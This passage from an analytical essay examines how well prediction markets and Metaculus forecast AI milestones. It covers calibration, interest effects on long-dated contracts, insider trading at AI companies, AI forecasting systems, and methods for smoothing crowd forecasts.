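| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 34% | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 37% | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Large language models | 316 | 34% | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24% | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
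| US politics | 6,146 | 36% | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

The AI markets had a Brier score of about 0.18 three days after opening, compared with 0.22 for the base rate alone. They were somewhat less informative than political markets early on and about equally informative near the end. Across all topics, new markets that took about a year to resolve added almost no information beyond the base rate.

The skill score mixes calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The post reports calibration separately only for Manifold as a whole. Prices were about 8 percentage points too high three days after opening, 6 at the midpoint and 1 near the end. The early bias is largely explained by new prices clustering around 50% when only about 36% of the markets resolved YES.

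Some of the bias may also arise because the post leaves out markets that resolved within seven days. A market on whether a model will come out this year can resolve YES in four days, but it normally can't resolve NO until December. The filter therefore removes quick YES outcomes and keeps the NOs, which makes the remaining prices look too high even if they were right. A commenter objected that the filter uses information traders didn't have at the time. The author agreed and said the post would go back to being a draft, so the table is a rough guide at best.

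*Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compared the two sites on resolved yes-or-no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold, scoring both over the same period. Metaculus was more accurate on average, and its forecasts tended to respond faster. This is some evidence against the idea that a market must beat an unpaid crowd, since Manifold's traders could have looked up the Metaculus forecast and bet on it. But bot-created markets may attract little interest, and Manifold has since made trading easier. The comparison also wasn't specific to AI. For newer data, wasabipesto, the developer of the site Brier.fyi, keeps a running comparison of Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket.

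### Why a distant contract can stay mispriced

Suppose a contract on an AI milestone has three years to run and YES trades at 6 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is only 2% can buy NO at 94 cents. If the trader is right, NO will pay 98 cents on average, an expected gain of 4 cents, which is 4.3% in total or 1.4% a year. If cash earns 4% a year, the same money would grow by 12.5% over the three years with no risk, so the trader does better holding cash even though YES is overpriced.

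(There are fees too. By the schedule in Le, Kalshi charges about 0.4 cents on a contract at this price, a tenth of the expected gain.)

The price has to rise further before such a trader steps in if the contract has more time left. The table assumes 4% interest on cash and none on the money tied up in the contract.

| Time until resolution | YES price at which betting on NO beats cash, if the true chance is 2% |
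|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.3 cents |
| 1 year | 5.8 cents |
| 3 years | 12.9 cents |
| 5 years | 19.5 cents |

The trader could also hope to sell early if the price falls to 2 cents next month. But other traders would have to push it down, and the same calculation applies to them.

Interest can keep a low price too high for years but gives it little room to stay too low. If YES trades at 1 cent when the true chance is 2%, buyers need little money to correct the price, and they double that money on average. Polymarket's price of 9% for AGI by 2027, in early 2026, may have been too high because of interest. If the deadline was the end of 2027, nearly two years away, YES could have traded at that price even if every trader thought the chance was 2%. If the deadline was the start of 2027, interest and the same 2% belief would explain a price of only about 6 cents.

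An exchange can remove most of this problem by paying interest on open positions. Paying interest only on idle cash makes it worse, because cash becomes more attractive relative to the contract. Anyone reading a long-dated price should check which of these the exchange does, at what rate, and whether the contract qualifies.

Forgone interest probably doesn't explain much of what Le found, though it works in the right direction. Buying the likelier side ties up more money, so favorites should be too cheap and longshots too expensive, which means a slope above 1. At the average slope of 1.32, a 70-cent price corresponds to a 75% chance. With interest at 4%, buyers would have to wait almost two years for it to account for that gap, and many of the contracts in Le's longest group must have had only a few months left. For those contracts, other explanations that Le considers, such as people overrating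 small chances or disagreeing strongly with one another, must matter more.

### How a release moves a monthly contract

Interest rates hardly affect the prices of monthly contracts on which company has the top-ranked AI model. Those prices depend mostly on how likely a rival is to release a better model before the deadline.

Suppose that Google leads the ranking with ten days left. Traders see a 10% chance that a rival will release a model that gets onto the ranking in time, and a 60% chance that such a model would take first place. Google's contract should then trade at 94 cents. If nothing happens, the price rises by about half a cent a day. If the rival announces its model, the price immediately drops to 40 cents, and when the new model's score appears on the ranking, it moves close to 0 or 100. A model released on the last day may come too late, because it needs time to collect users'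 votes.

Well-calibrated prices would therefore produce many small rises and an occasional collapse. This pattern also makes calibration hard to check. If favorites priced at 90 cents win 90% of the time, a year of monthly contracts has a 28% chance of passing without an upset, compared with 69% if they win 97% of the time. A year without an upset is thus only weak evidence that 90 cents was too low. Daily prices don't help much, since all thirty of a month's prices depend on the same outcome.

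Contracts on release dates have a different weakness. An exchange often lists the same question with several deadlines, and Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, treat each set as a single forecast of the date. A week before the US struck Iran on 28 February 2026, Polymarket's contract for a strike by that day traded at 20 cents, while the one for 31 December traded at 75. Traders thought a strike by the end of the year was likely, but that if it happened, there was only a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) of it coming by the end of February.

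Fan and colleagues then split the information in the prices of 282 sets of geopolitical contracts into two parts, whether an event would happen and when. They measured the timing part by how much better the prices predicted the date than a forecast that spread the same overall probability evenly over the remaining days. Timing made up only about an eighth of the information. One day before the first news report, prices were on the right side of 50% for 56% of the 208 unscheduled events in their sample. They were right on all 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates were known in advance.

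AI releases are usually more like the unscheduled events. If the same pattern holds for them, a low price on "released by Friday" is weak evidence about whether the model is coming, and a high price on "released by December" is weak evidence about which month it will arrive. Fan and colleagues also explain why a platform's overall accuracy can be high despite this. Polymarket reported that prices were on the right side of 50% in 90.4% of markets a month before they resolved. But 74% of its yes-or-no markets resolve NO, so a price that always stayed low would be right most of the time without ever predicting a YES.

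### Trading by people inside AI companies

Some people at the company do know the date. In the monthly example, an employee who knew that the rival would announce its model the next day could buy NO on Google at 6 cents and see it rise to 60 cents after the announcement. Someone who knew that no release was coming could make only 6 cents on a 94-cent contract. Inside knowledge pays best when outsiders don't expect the event. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases on Polymarket involved contracts on whether something would happen by a given date.

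OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications, told staff about the firing in an internal message, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't name the person or describe the trades.

The data firm Unusual Whales looked for similar trades and flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events since 2023, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Use of Confidential Data on Prediction Markets*. Thirteen of the accounts were new and staked $309,486 in total just before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT browser. This pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the traders had confidential information, because a search for well-timed bets will also pick up people who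 guessed right.

The best-documented insider trading case at an AI company involved bets on search rankings, not AI. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with wire fraud, money laundering and violating the Commodity Exchange Act. They allege that he made over $1.2 million on Polymarket by betting on which people would top Google's 2025 search rankings. He allegedly changed his bets from October to December as the internal data changed (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*). Google put him on leave and said he had used a tool open to all employees. In September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, 2026, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*).

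By October 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had brought four insider-trading cases over prediction markets. According to National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets*, they involved government information, corporate information, a speaker's planned remarks and a former official's own attendance at a speech. The agency argues that the trader broke a duty to the source of the information. An employee who bets on a secret release date fits that theory well. A company that bet on its own release date might not, since it would be using its own information. Polymarket's rules would still forbid the company's bet, because they ban trading by anyone who can influence the outcome.

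### Do insiders make the prices better?

The argument for letting insiders trade is that their information makes prices more accurate. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that Kalshi and Polymarket courted people with inside information as a source of "signal". Bartlett and O'Hara describe an example from February 2026, when Kalshi had a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, fraternity brothers bought NO, and the price of YES fell from about 70 cents to 30. Bezos didn't go, so the fall in price reduced its squared error from about 0.49 to 0.09.

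The argument against insider trading is that other traders lose money to the insiders. Market makers, the traders who keep standing offers to buy and sell, can widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to cover these losses, but in the standard theory they leave if there are too many insiders. Everyone else then trades at worse prices or not at all, and the price reflects less of what they know.

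Bartlett and O'Hara found that trades in Kalshi's single-name markets carried more private information than trades in its other markets, but the gap between buying and selling prices was only slightly wider. Market makers also earned more than twice as much per contract in single-name markets, 1.91 cents compared with 0.82. They won on 63.4% of contracts, making 16.34 cents on each, and lost 23.13 cents on each of the rest. Their profits from ordinary customers who overpaid for YES more than covered their losses to insiders.

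The fear that insiders drive everyone away looks exaggerated for Kalshi at present. But market makers stay because customers overpay for YES, which also makes these contracts badly calibrated. If customers stopped overpaying, prices would be better calibrated, but market makers would earn less to offset their losses to insiders. A small market on AI model releases, where a few hundred employees may know the answer, might then lose its market makers.

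It also isn't clear that markets need insiders very much. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, in which 3.14% of accounts, or about 54,000, were responsible for most of the movement of prices toward the truth. The study identified only 1,950 accounts as candidates for trading on non-public information. These counts don't settle how much insiders matter, since one insider may move a price more than a thousand hobbyists. But most of the well-informed traders seem simply to be good at forecasting.

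The value of an insider's trade depends on its timing. Fan and colleagues found that a small group of large accounts earned most of the profit from betting on dates, but once the current price was known, no group's trades helped predict whether an event would happen within days. A bet placed the night before a launch makes the final price more accurate and improves the exchange's record, but it gives the public only a few hours' notice. For questions about AGI in the 2030s, there may be no insider who knows the answer.

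Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, has argued that open trading makes insiders easy to catch. In The Block's *'You're committing crime in broad daylight'* (2026), he says that about 100 people complained within minutes when George Santos, a former congressman, bet on his own attendance at the State of the Union address. Most insiders are less well known than Santos, and an engineer at an AI company who buys a few hundred contracts through a friend would be much harder to spot.

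### Automated forecasters

By mid-2026, some traders looking for mispriced contracts were AI systems, typically commercial language models with extra software that takes them through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's Scott Alexander tried one for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asking whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. For $8, it read 212 sources in five minutes and answered 7%. A competing system said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Careful-looking forecasts can now be produced cheaply, though the agreement among these three doesn't show that any of them is right.

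These systems forecast much better when they can do research. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 only the text of 3,000 Polymarket questions. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, only slightly better than the 0.216 for always forecasting the base rate. On about 95 science and technology questions, the best of the four scored 0.159.

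Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave the models recent news. OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.135 (lower is better) on 334 Metaculus questions from 2024, which resolved about 38 days later on average. An earlier study measured a human crowd at 0.149, but on different questions, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Lu also compared the models with expert forecasters on some of the same questions, and the experts were clearly better.

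Later systems have closed most of that gap. In May 2026 the best unmodified models were approaching the Metaculus community prediction. Alexander estimated that the best systems, with good research software added, would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale in July, compared with 36 for its professional forecasters. He expected them to match the professionals around the end of the year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a projection from another benchmark that also puts parity in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

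Tournament results are consistent with this, though they are noisy. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans came first and second, and a system from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer Cup, the same system was around 40th, while two humans and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again.

The money may affect prices more than the rankings do. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander argues that a good human forecaster could also find these pricing errors, but would need hours for each one and could invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected. A program can check hundreds of markets every week. The founder's result may not be typical, though, because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. Some systems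 are also tested on contracts about AI itself, such as the Kalshi markets on model rankings in the benchmark *Prediction Arena* (2026).

Alexander asked the founder whether he could do it again. The founder said no, because his system had already taken the easy profits and others were now competing for the rest. If he is right, a neglected short contract on Kalshi should be better priced in late 2026 than in most of the data Le studied, which end in 2025.

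Automated traders could also make prices jump together. Li and colleagues found that different models tended to make their largest errors on the same questions. The average correlation between their squared errors was 0.62 on events after mid-2025. A hundred programs built on three or four similar models therefore provide fewer than a hundred independent opinions. If they all make the same error in interpreting an announcement, they may move the price in seconds, and there may be few people left to take the other side of the trade.

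None of this changes the cost of waiting, so a contract for 2029 can stay overpriced however many programs notice.

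## Can a crowd forecast be made steadier without losing accuracy?

The simplest way to steady a forecast is to publish its average over the past month instead of today's value. Random errors largely cancel, but real news takes a month to show up in full.

Suppose the true probability of a milestone has long been 30% and jumps to 60% on the day a company announces a breakthrough. One forecast follows the jump at once but has a new random error every day, typically 5 percentage points. A 30-day average of that forecast has almost no random error but rises by only one point a day.

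| Day (the jump is day 1) | 30-day average | Its squared error | Prompt forecast's typical squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.084 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.040 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.010 | 0.0025 |
| 25 | 55% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 30 | 60% | 0 | 0.0025 |

These are errors relative to the true probability, and they add directly to the expected Brier score. Over the 30 days they total about 0.86 for the average and 0.075 for the prompt forecast. In quiet times the average does better by only about 0.0024 a day, so it has the lower total error in the long run only if jumps this large happen less than about once a year. If the daily errors were 10 points instead of 5, it would have the lower total as long as the jumps were at least three months apart.

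With 5-point errors and one such jump a year, the best averaging window is about six days, which cuts the average squared error to a third of that of either the prompt forecast or the 30-day average. So some smoothing can make a forecast both steadier and more accurate, but choosing the window requires a rough idea of how noisy the forecast is and how often big news arrives.

This assumes that each day's error is gone the next day. Rasooly and Rozzi's random bets on Manifold caused price errors that lasted for weeks, so a six-day average would hardly have reduced them. A moving average also moves predictably. On day 5 of the example, anyone who knows about the announcement can see that the average has another 25 points to rise, so it is no longer a martingale.

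### Giving each piece of news a fixed weight

Foster and Stine first check whether a forecast moves too much. They add up the squared changes in the probability that the outcome will fall below a fixed value, such as a date, and compare the total with its expected value, p(1 − p).

The first test used 250 simulated series whose forecasts were correct by construction. Every series started at 75%, so the expected total was 0.1875. The estimate was 0.179, with a standard error of about 0.02, and the totals for individual series ranged from almost zero to far above the average. A forecast that moved 20% too much would raise the expected total by 0.0375, which is less than two of those standard errors, so even 250 independent questions would barely reveal the excess movement.

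If the total is too high, Foster and Stine apply a filter. Suppose a forecast is at 50%, and a product launch on Monday raises it by 12 points. Nothing else happens, but only 6 of those points remain on Tuesday and 3 on Wednesday. The filter replaces 12, 6 and 3 with their average, 7, so the forecast rises to 57% on Monday and stays there.

Filtering reduces the total squared error because the launch should have the same effect on the forecast on all three days. If the right effect is 5 points, the original errors are 7, 1 and −2, and their squares add up to 54. The filtered forecast is off by 2 points each day, so its squared errors add up to 12. The reduction of 42 would be the same whatever the right effect was, because it equals the sum of the squared distances of the original values, 12, 6 and 3, from their average.

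The filter can still make the forecast worse on a single day. If the right effect was 12 points, the original forecast was exactly right on Monday and the filtered one was 5 points too low. Foster and Stine prove only that the filter doesn't increase the expected squared error summed over the whole series, assuming that each period's new information is uncorrelated with everything before it and that the weights are known. They don't prove that the filtered forecast moves less.

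The forecast moved less in a test on professional basketball. The models were fitted to 3,461 games, with the score recorded every 15 seconds, and tested on 1,161 games from the following season. Every forecast started at 50%, so the squared changes should have added up to 0.25.

| Forecast of the winner | Average total of squared changes | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the score difference | 0.437 | 0.1649 |
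| Also allowing for the time left | 0.377 | 0.1598 |
| The second forecast, filtered | 0.253 | 0.1589 |

The filter removed a third of the movement and slightly improved accuracy. Allowing for the time left improved accuracy more than five times as much, which makes sense because a five-point lead predicts the winner far better with ten seconds left than in the first quarter.

The filter would be hard to use on AI milestones. Nobody knows on Monday that the launch will count for only 3 points by Wednesday, so an analyst has to study many similar series that have already finished to learn how such effects usually fade. Basketball has thousands of these series, but the monthly contracts on the best AI model have a few dozen at most, and no AGI question has resolved. The filter also sometimes produces probabilities below 0% or above 100%.

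### Discounting forecasts made before the news

A moving average forgets old forecasts at the same rate whether or not anything has happened. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, propose a method that mostly forgets them when the crowd seems to have changed its mind. It has four steps:

1. Put the forecasts in order of arrival and treat every gap between two forecasts as a possible moment of change. Before looking at the forecasts themselves, assume a one-in-ten chance of a change in each gap. The latest change is then more likely to be recent than old.
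2. For each gap, sort the forecasts before and after it into five bins, from 0–20% up to 80–100%. Calculate how likely those counts would be if the two groups came from different distributions. The likelihood is highest when each group is concentrated in a few bins.
3. Combine the results of the first two steps, using Bayes' theorem, to get the probability that each gap contains the latest change.
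4. Weight each forecast by the probability that it came after the latest change, and take the weighted median.

In a simplified example with three possible moments of change, Hassoun and colleagues calculate probabilities of 0.5%, 95.9% and 3.7%. Forecasts made between the first and second moments get a weight of 0.005, and those between the second and third get 0.963. If the data show no clear change, the weights decline gradually with age.

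The test used 650 yes-or-no Metaculus questions, which on average were open for 145 days and received 893 forecasts. The Brier scores are averages over an early, a middle and a late date while each question was open.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Kairosis | 0.137 |
| Median of all forecasts | 0.143 |
| Median of the latest 20% | 0.143 |
| Median with exponentially declining weights | 0.151 |

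Kairosis scored about 4% better than the plain median. The exponential weights did worst, probably because they declined so fast that the newest seven forecasts held about half the total weight. Favoring recent forecasts can therefore make a crowd forecast less accurate and less steady.

The test doesn't show that Kairosis would beat the number Metaculus publishes. Hassoun and colleagues didn't compare it with the site's recency weights. They also couldn't tell which forecasts came from the same person, so their plain median includes forecasts that people had since replaced, while the community prediction counts only each person's latest. On more than 200 questions about quantities, the gain was about one and a half standard errors above zero. Those tests also used single-number forecasts, not the full probability curves that people enter on AGI questions.

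Hassoun and colleagues also don't report how much the Kairosis forecasts moved. The forecasts should be steady in quiet periods, but they can jump when the method detects a change, and the method can't distinguish a change caused by news from one caused by a different set of forecasters. If the 60 or so newcomers who joined an AGI question in April 2022 made clearly different forecasts from the earlier ones, a method like this might have treated their arrival as a change in the evidence and discounted the earlier forecasts.

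The five wide bins cause the opposite problem for small probabilities. If every forecaster raised their probability of AGI within a year from 2% to 18%, all the forecasts would stay in the lowest bin, and the method would register no change.

### Weighting the best forecasters, or using only them

The Metaculus Prediction, which the site retired in November 2024, gave more weight to forecasters with good records and pushed the combined forecast away from 50%. A similar adjustment would correct market prices whose calibration slope is above 1. In Metaculus's 2023 analysis, the Metaculus Prediction scored 12% better than the community prediction on yes-or-no AI questions but slightly worse on continuous ones, on both the log score and the CRPS.

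Pushing forecasts away from 50% can make them more accurate but less steady. For example, raising the odds to the power of 1.5 turns a move from 40% to 60% into a move from 35% to 65%.

Metaculus doesn't explain in its FAQ why it dropped the Metaculus Prediction. According to the FAQ, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107 on questions of all kinds that resolved in 2021, compared with 0.108 for the community prediction. With a gain that small, Metaculus may have preferred a simple median that anyone can recalculate to a complicated proprietary model, but that is a guess.

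A larger crowd helps too, though the benefit shrinks quickly. On 163 yes-or-no Metaculus questions, the community prediction's average Brier score was 0.236 with two forecasters, 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. These figures overstate the benefit because later forecasters often had more news to draw on. Across 626 questions, each doubling of the crowd was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower, but the 95% interval just included no improvement.

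The median forecast also changes more when a crowd is small. It changed by an average of 11.6 points when a crowd grew from two people to four, 7.2 points from eight to 16, and 7.4 points from 16 to 32. The median can therefore keep changing after most of the gain in accuracy is over.

Using only the best forecasters doesn't seem to help much. On up to 1,033 yes-or-no questions, the five people with the best records at the time did worse as a group than everyone else. The best 30 beat everyone else on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. But no group of top forecasters clearly beat the whole crowd, and the whole crowd did better on average on questions with at least 100 forecasters. Even removing the people with the worst records made the forecast slightly less accurate.

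The Metaculus Prediction beat all of these groups in most comparisons. Giving good forecasters more weight seems better than ignoring the rest. But the records used to pick the best forecasters also rewarded participation, and some of those forecasters may have left old forecasts unchanged while the larger crowd kept updating. A small team that a platform pays to update regularly could do better.

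### Why small steps go with accuracy

Individual forecasters who move in small steps do tend to be more accurate. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who forecast geopolitical events between 2011 and 2015. They measured people's updating habits on half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half. Those who made frequent, small updates had an average Brier score of 0.146, while those who made rare, large ones scored 0.216. (The published scores run from 0 to 2, so these are half the original figures.)

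People who made small updates had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct later. People who updated often started out no better than anyone else but improved more as news came in.

Smoothing an aggregate forecast makes its changes smaller but doesn't improve the underlying forecast. Atanasov and colleagues tested something similar by recalculating everyone's forecasts with updates up to 30% smaller. This made the final forecasts up to 4% less accurate. Making the updates 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy by 0.3%.

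Atanasov and colleagues also found that the forecasts moved too much on average by Augenblick and Rabin's measure. Both findings can be true because a forecaster can move too much and still stop too soon. For example, a forecaster might carelessly start at 80% when the evidence supports 30%, then later correct to 40%. The 40-point change counts as excess movement, but shrinking it by 30% would leave the forecast at 52%, further from 30%. A first forecast closer to 30% would have reduced both the excess movement and the remaining error.

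Training seems to make forecasters steadier without making them less accurate. The organizers randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of training in starting from base rates and combining several sources. Trained forecasters were more accurate, and their updates were 12% smaller, although the training never told them to make small updates. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the smaller updates account for 29% of the gain in accuracy.

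A platform can also encourage people to update more often. Metaculus emails forecasters before it withdraws an old forecast, but they can reaffirm the same number. In the geopolitical data, people who often re-entered an unchanged forecast were slightly less accurate, though this result didn't hold in every sample.

### How to judge a sudden move

Readers usually can't change how a site combines its forecasts, but they can check a surprising move themselves. Suppose a Metaculus question on when AGI will arrive has 1,741 standing forecasts, and its median moves from July 2032 to July 2031 in one week.

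1. **Convert the move into a change in the probability of a fixed date.** If the forecast has about the same shape as in August 2025, the chance of AGI by July 2031 has risen from about 45% to 50%. With five years left, a typical change is about 3 points a week if news arrives evenly. A 5-point move is larger than usual but not alarming, even though "a year earlier in a week" sounds dramatic.
2. **Find out how many people or how much money moved it.** By the square-root rule, about 40 new forecasts could easily have caused the move. Check whether they came from newcomers or from people revising earlier forecasts. Three new forecasts could have moved the median only about four months earlier, so if only three arrived, look for withdrawals. In a market, look at the trades made during the move and the offers now standing near the price.
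3. **Look at related questions.** If a new model caused the move, forecasts of benchmark scores and of weakly general AI should probably have moved as well. If only one question moved, the cause may be a clarified rule or a few enthusiastic newcomers. If several moved, check whether the same people forecast on all of them, since their agreement then adds little.
4. **Check again later, and see whether anyone has been active in the meantime.** A move that survives dozens of new forecasts or a busy week of trading deserves more weight. A price that simply stays put in a quiet market doesn't, as the random bets on Manifold showed.
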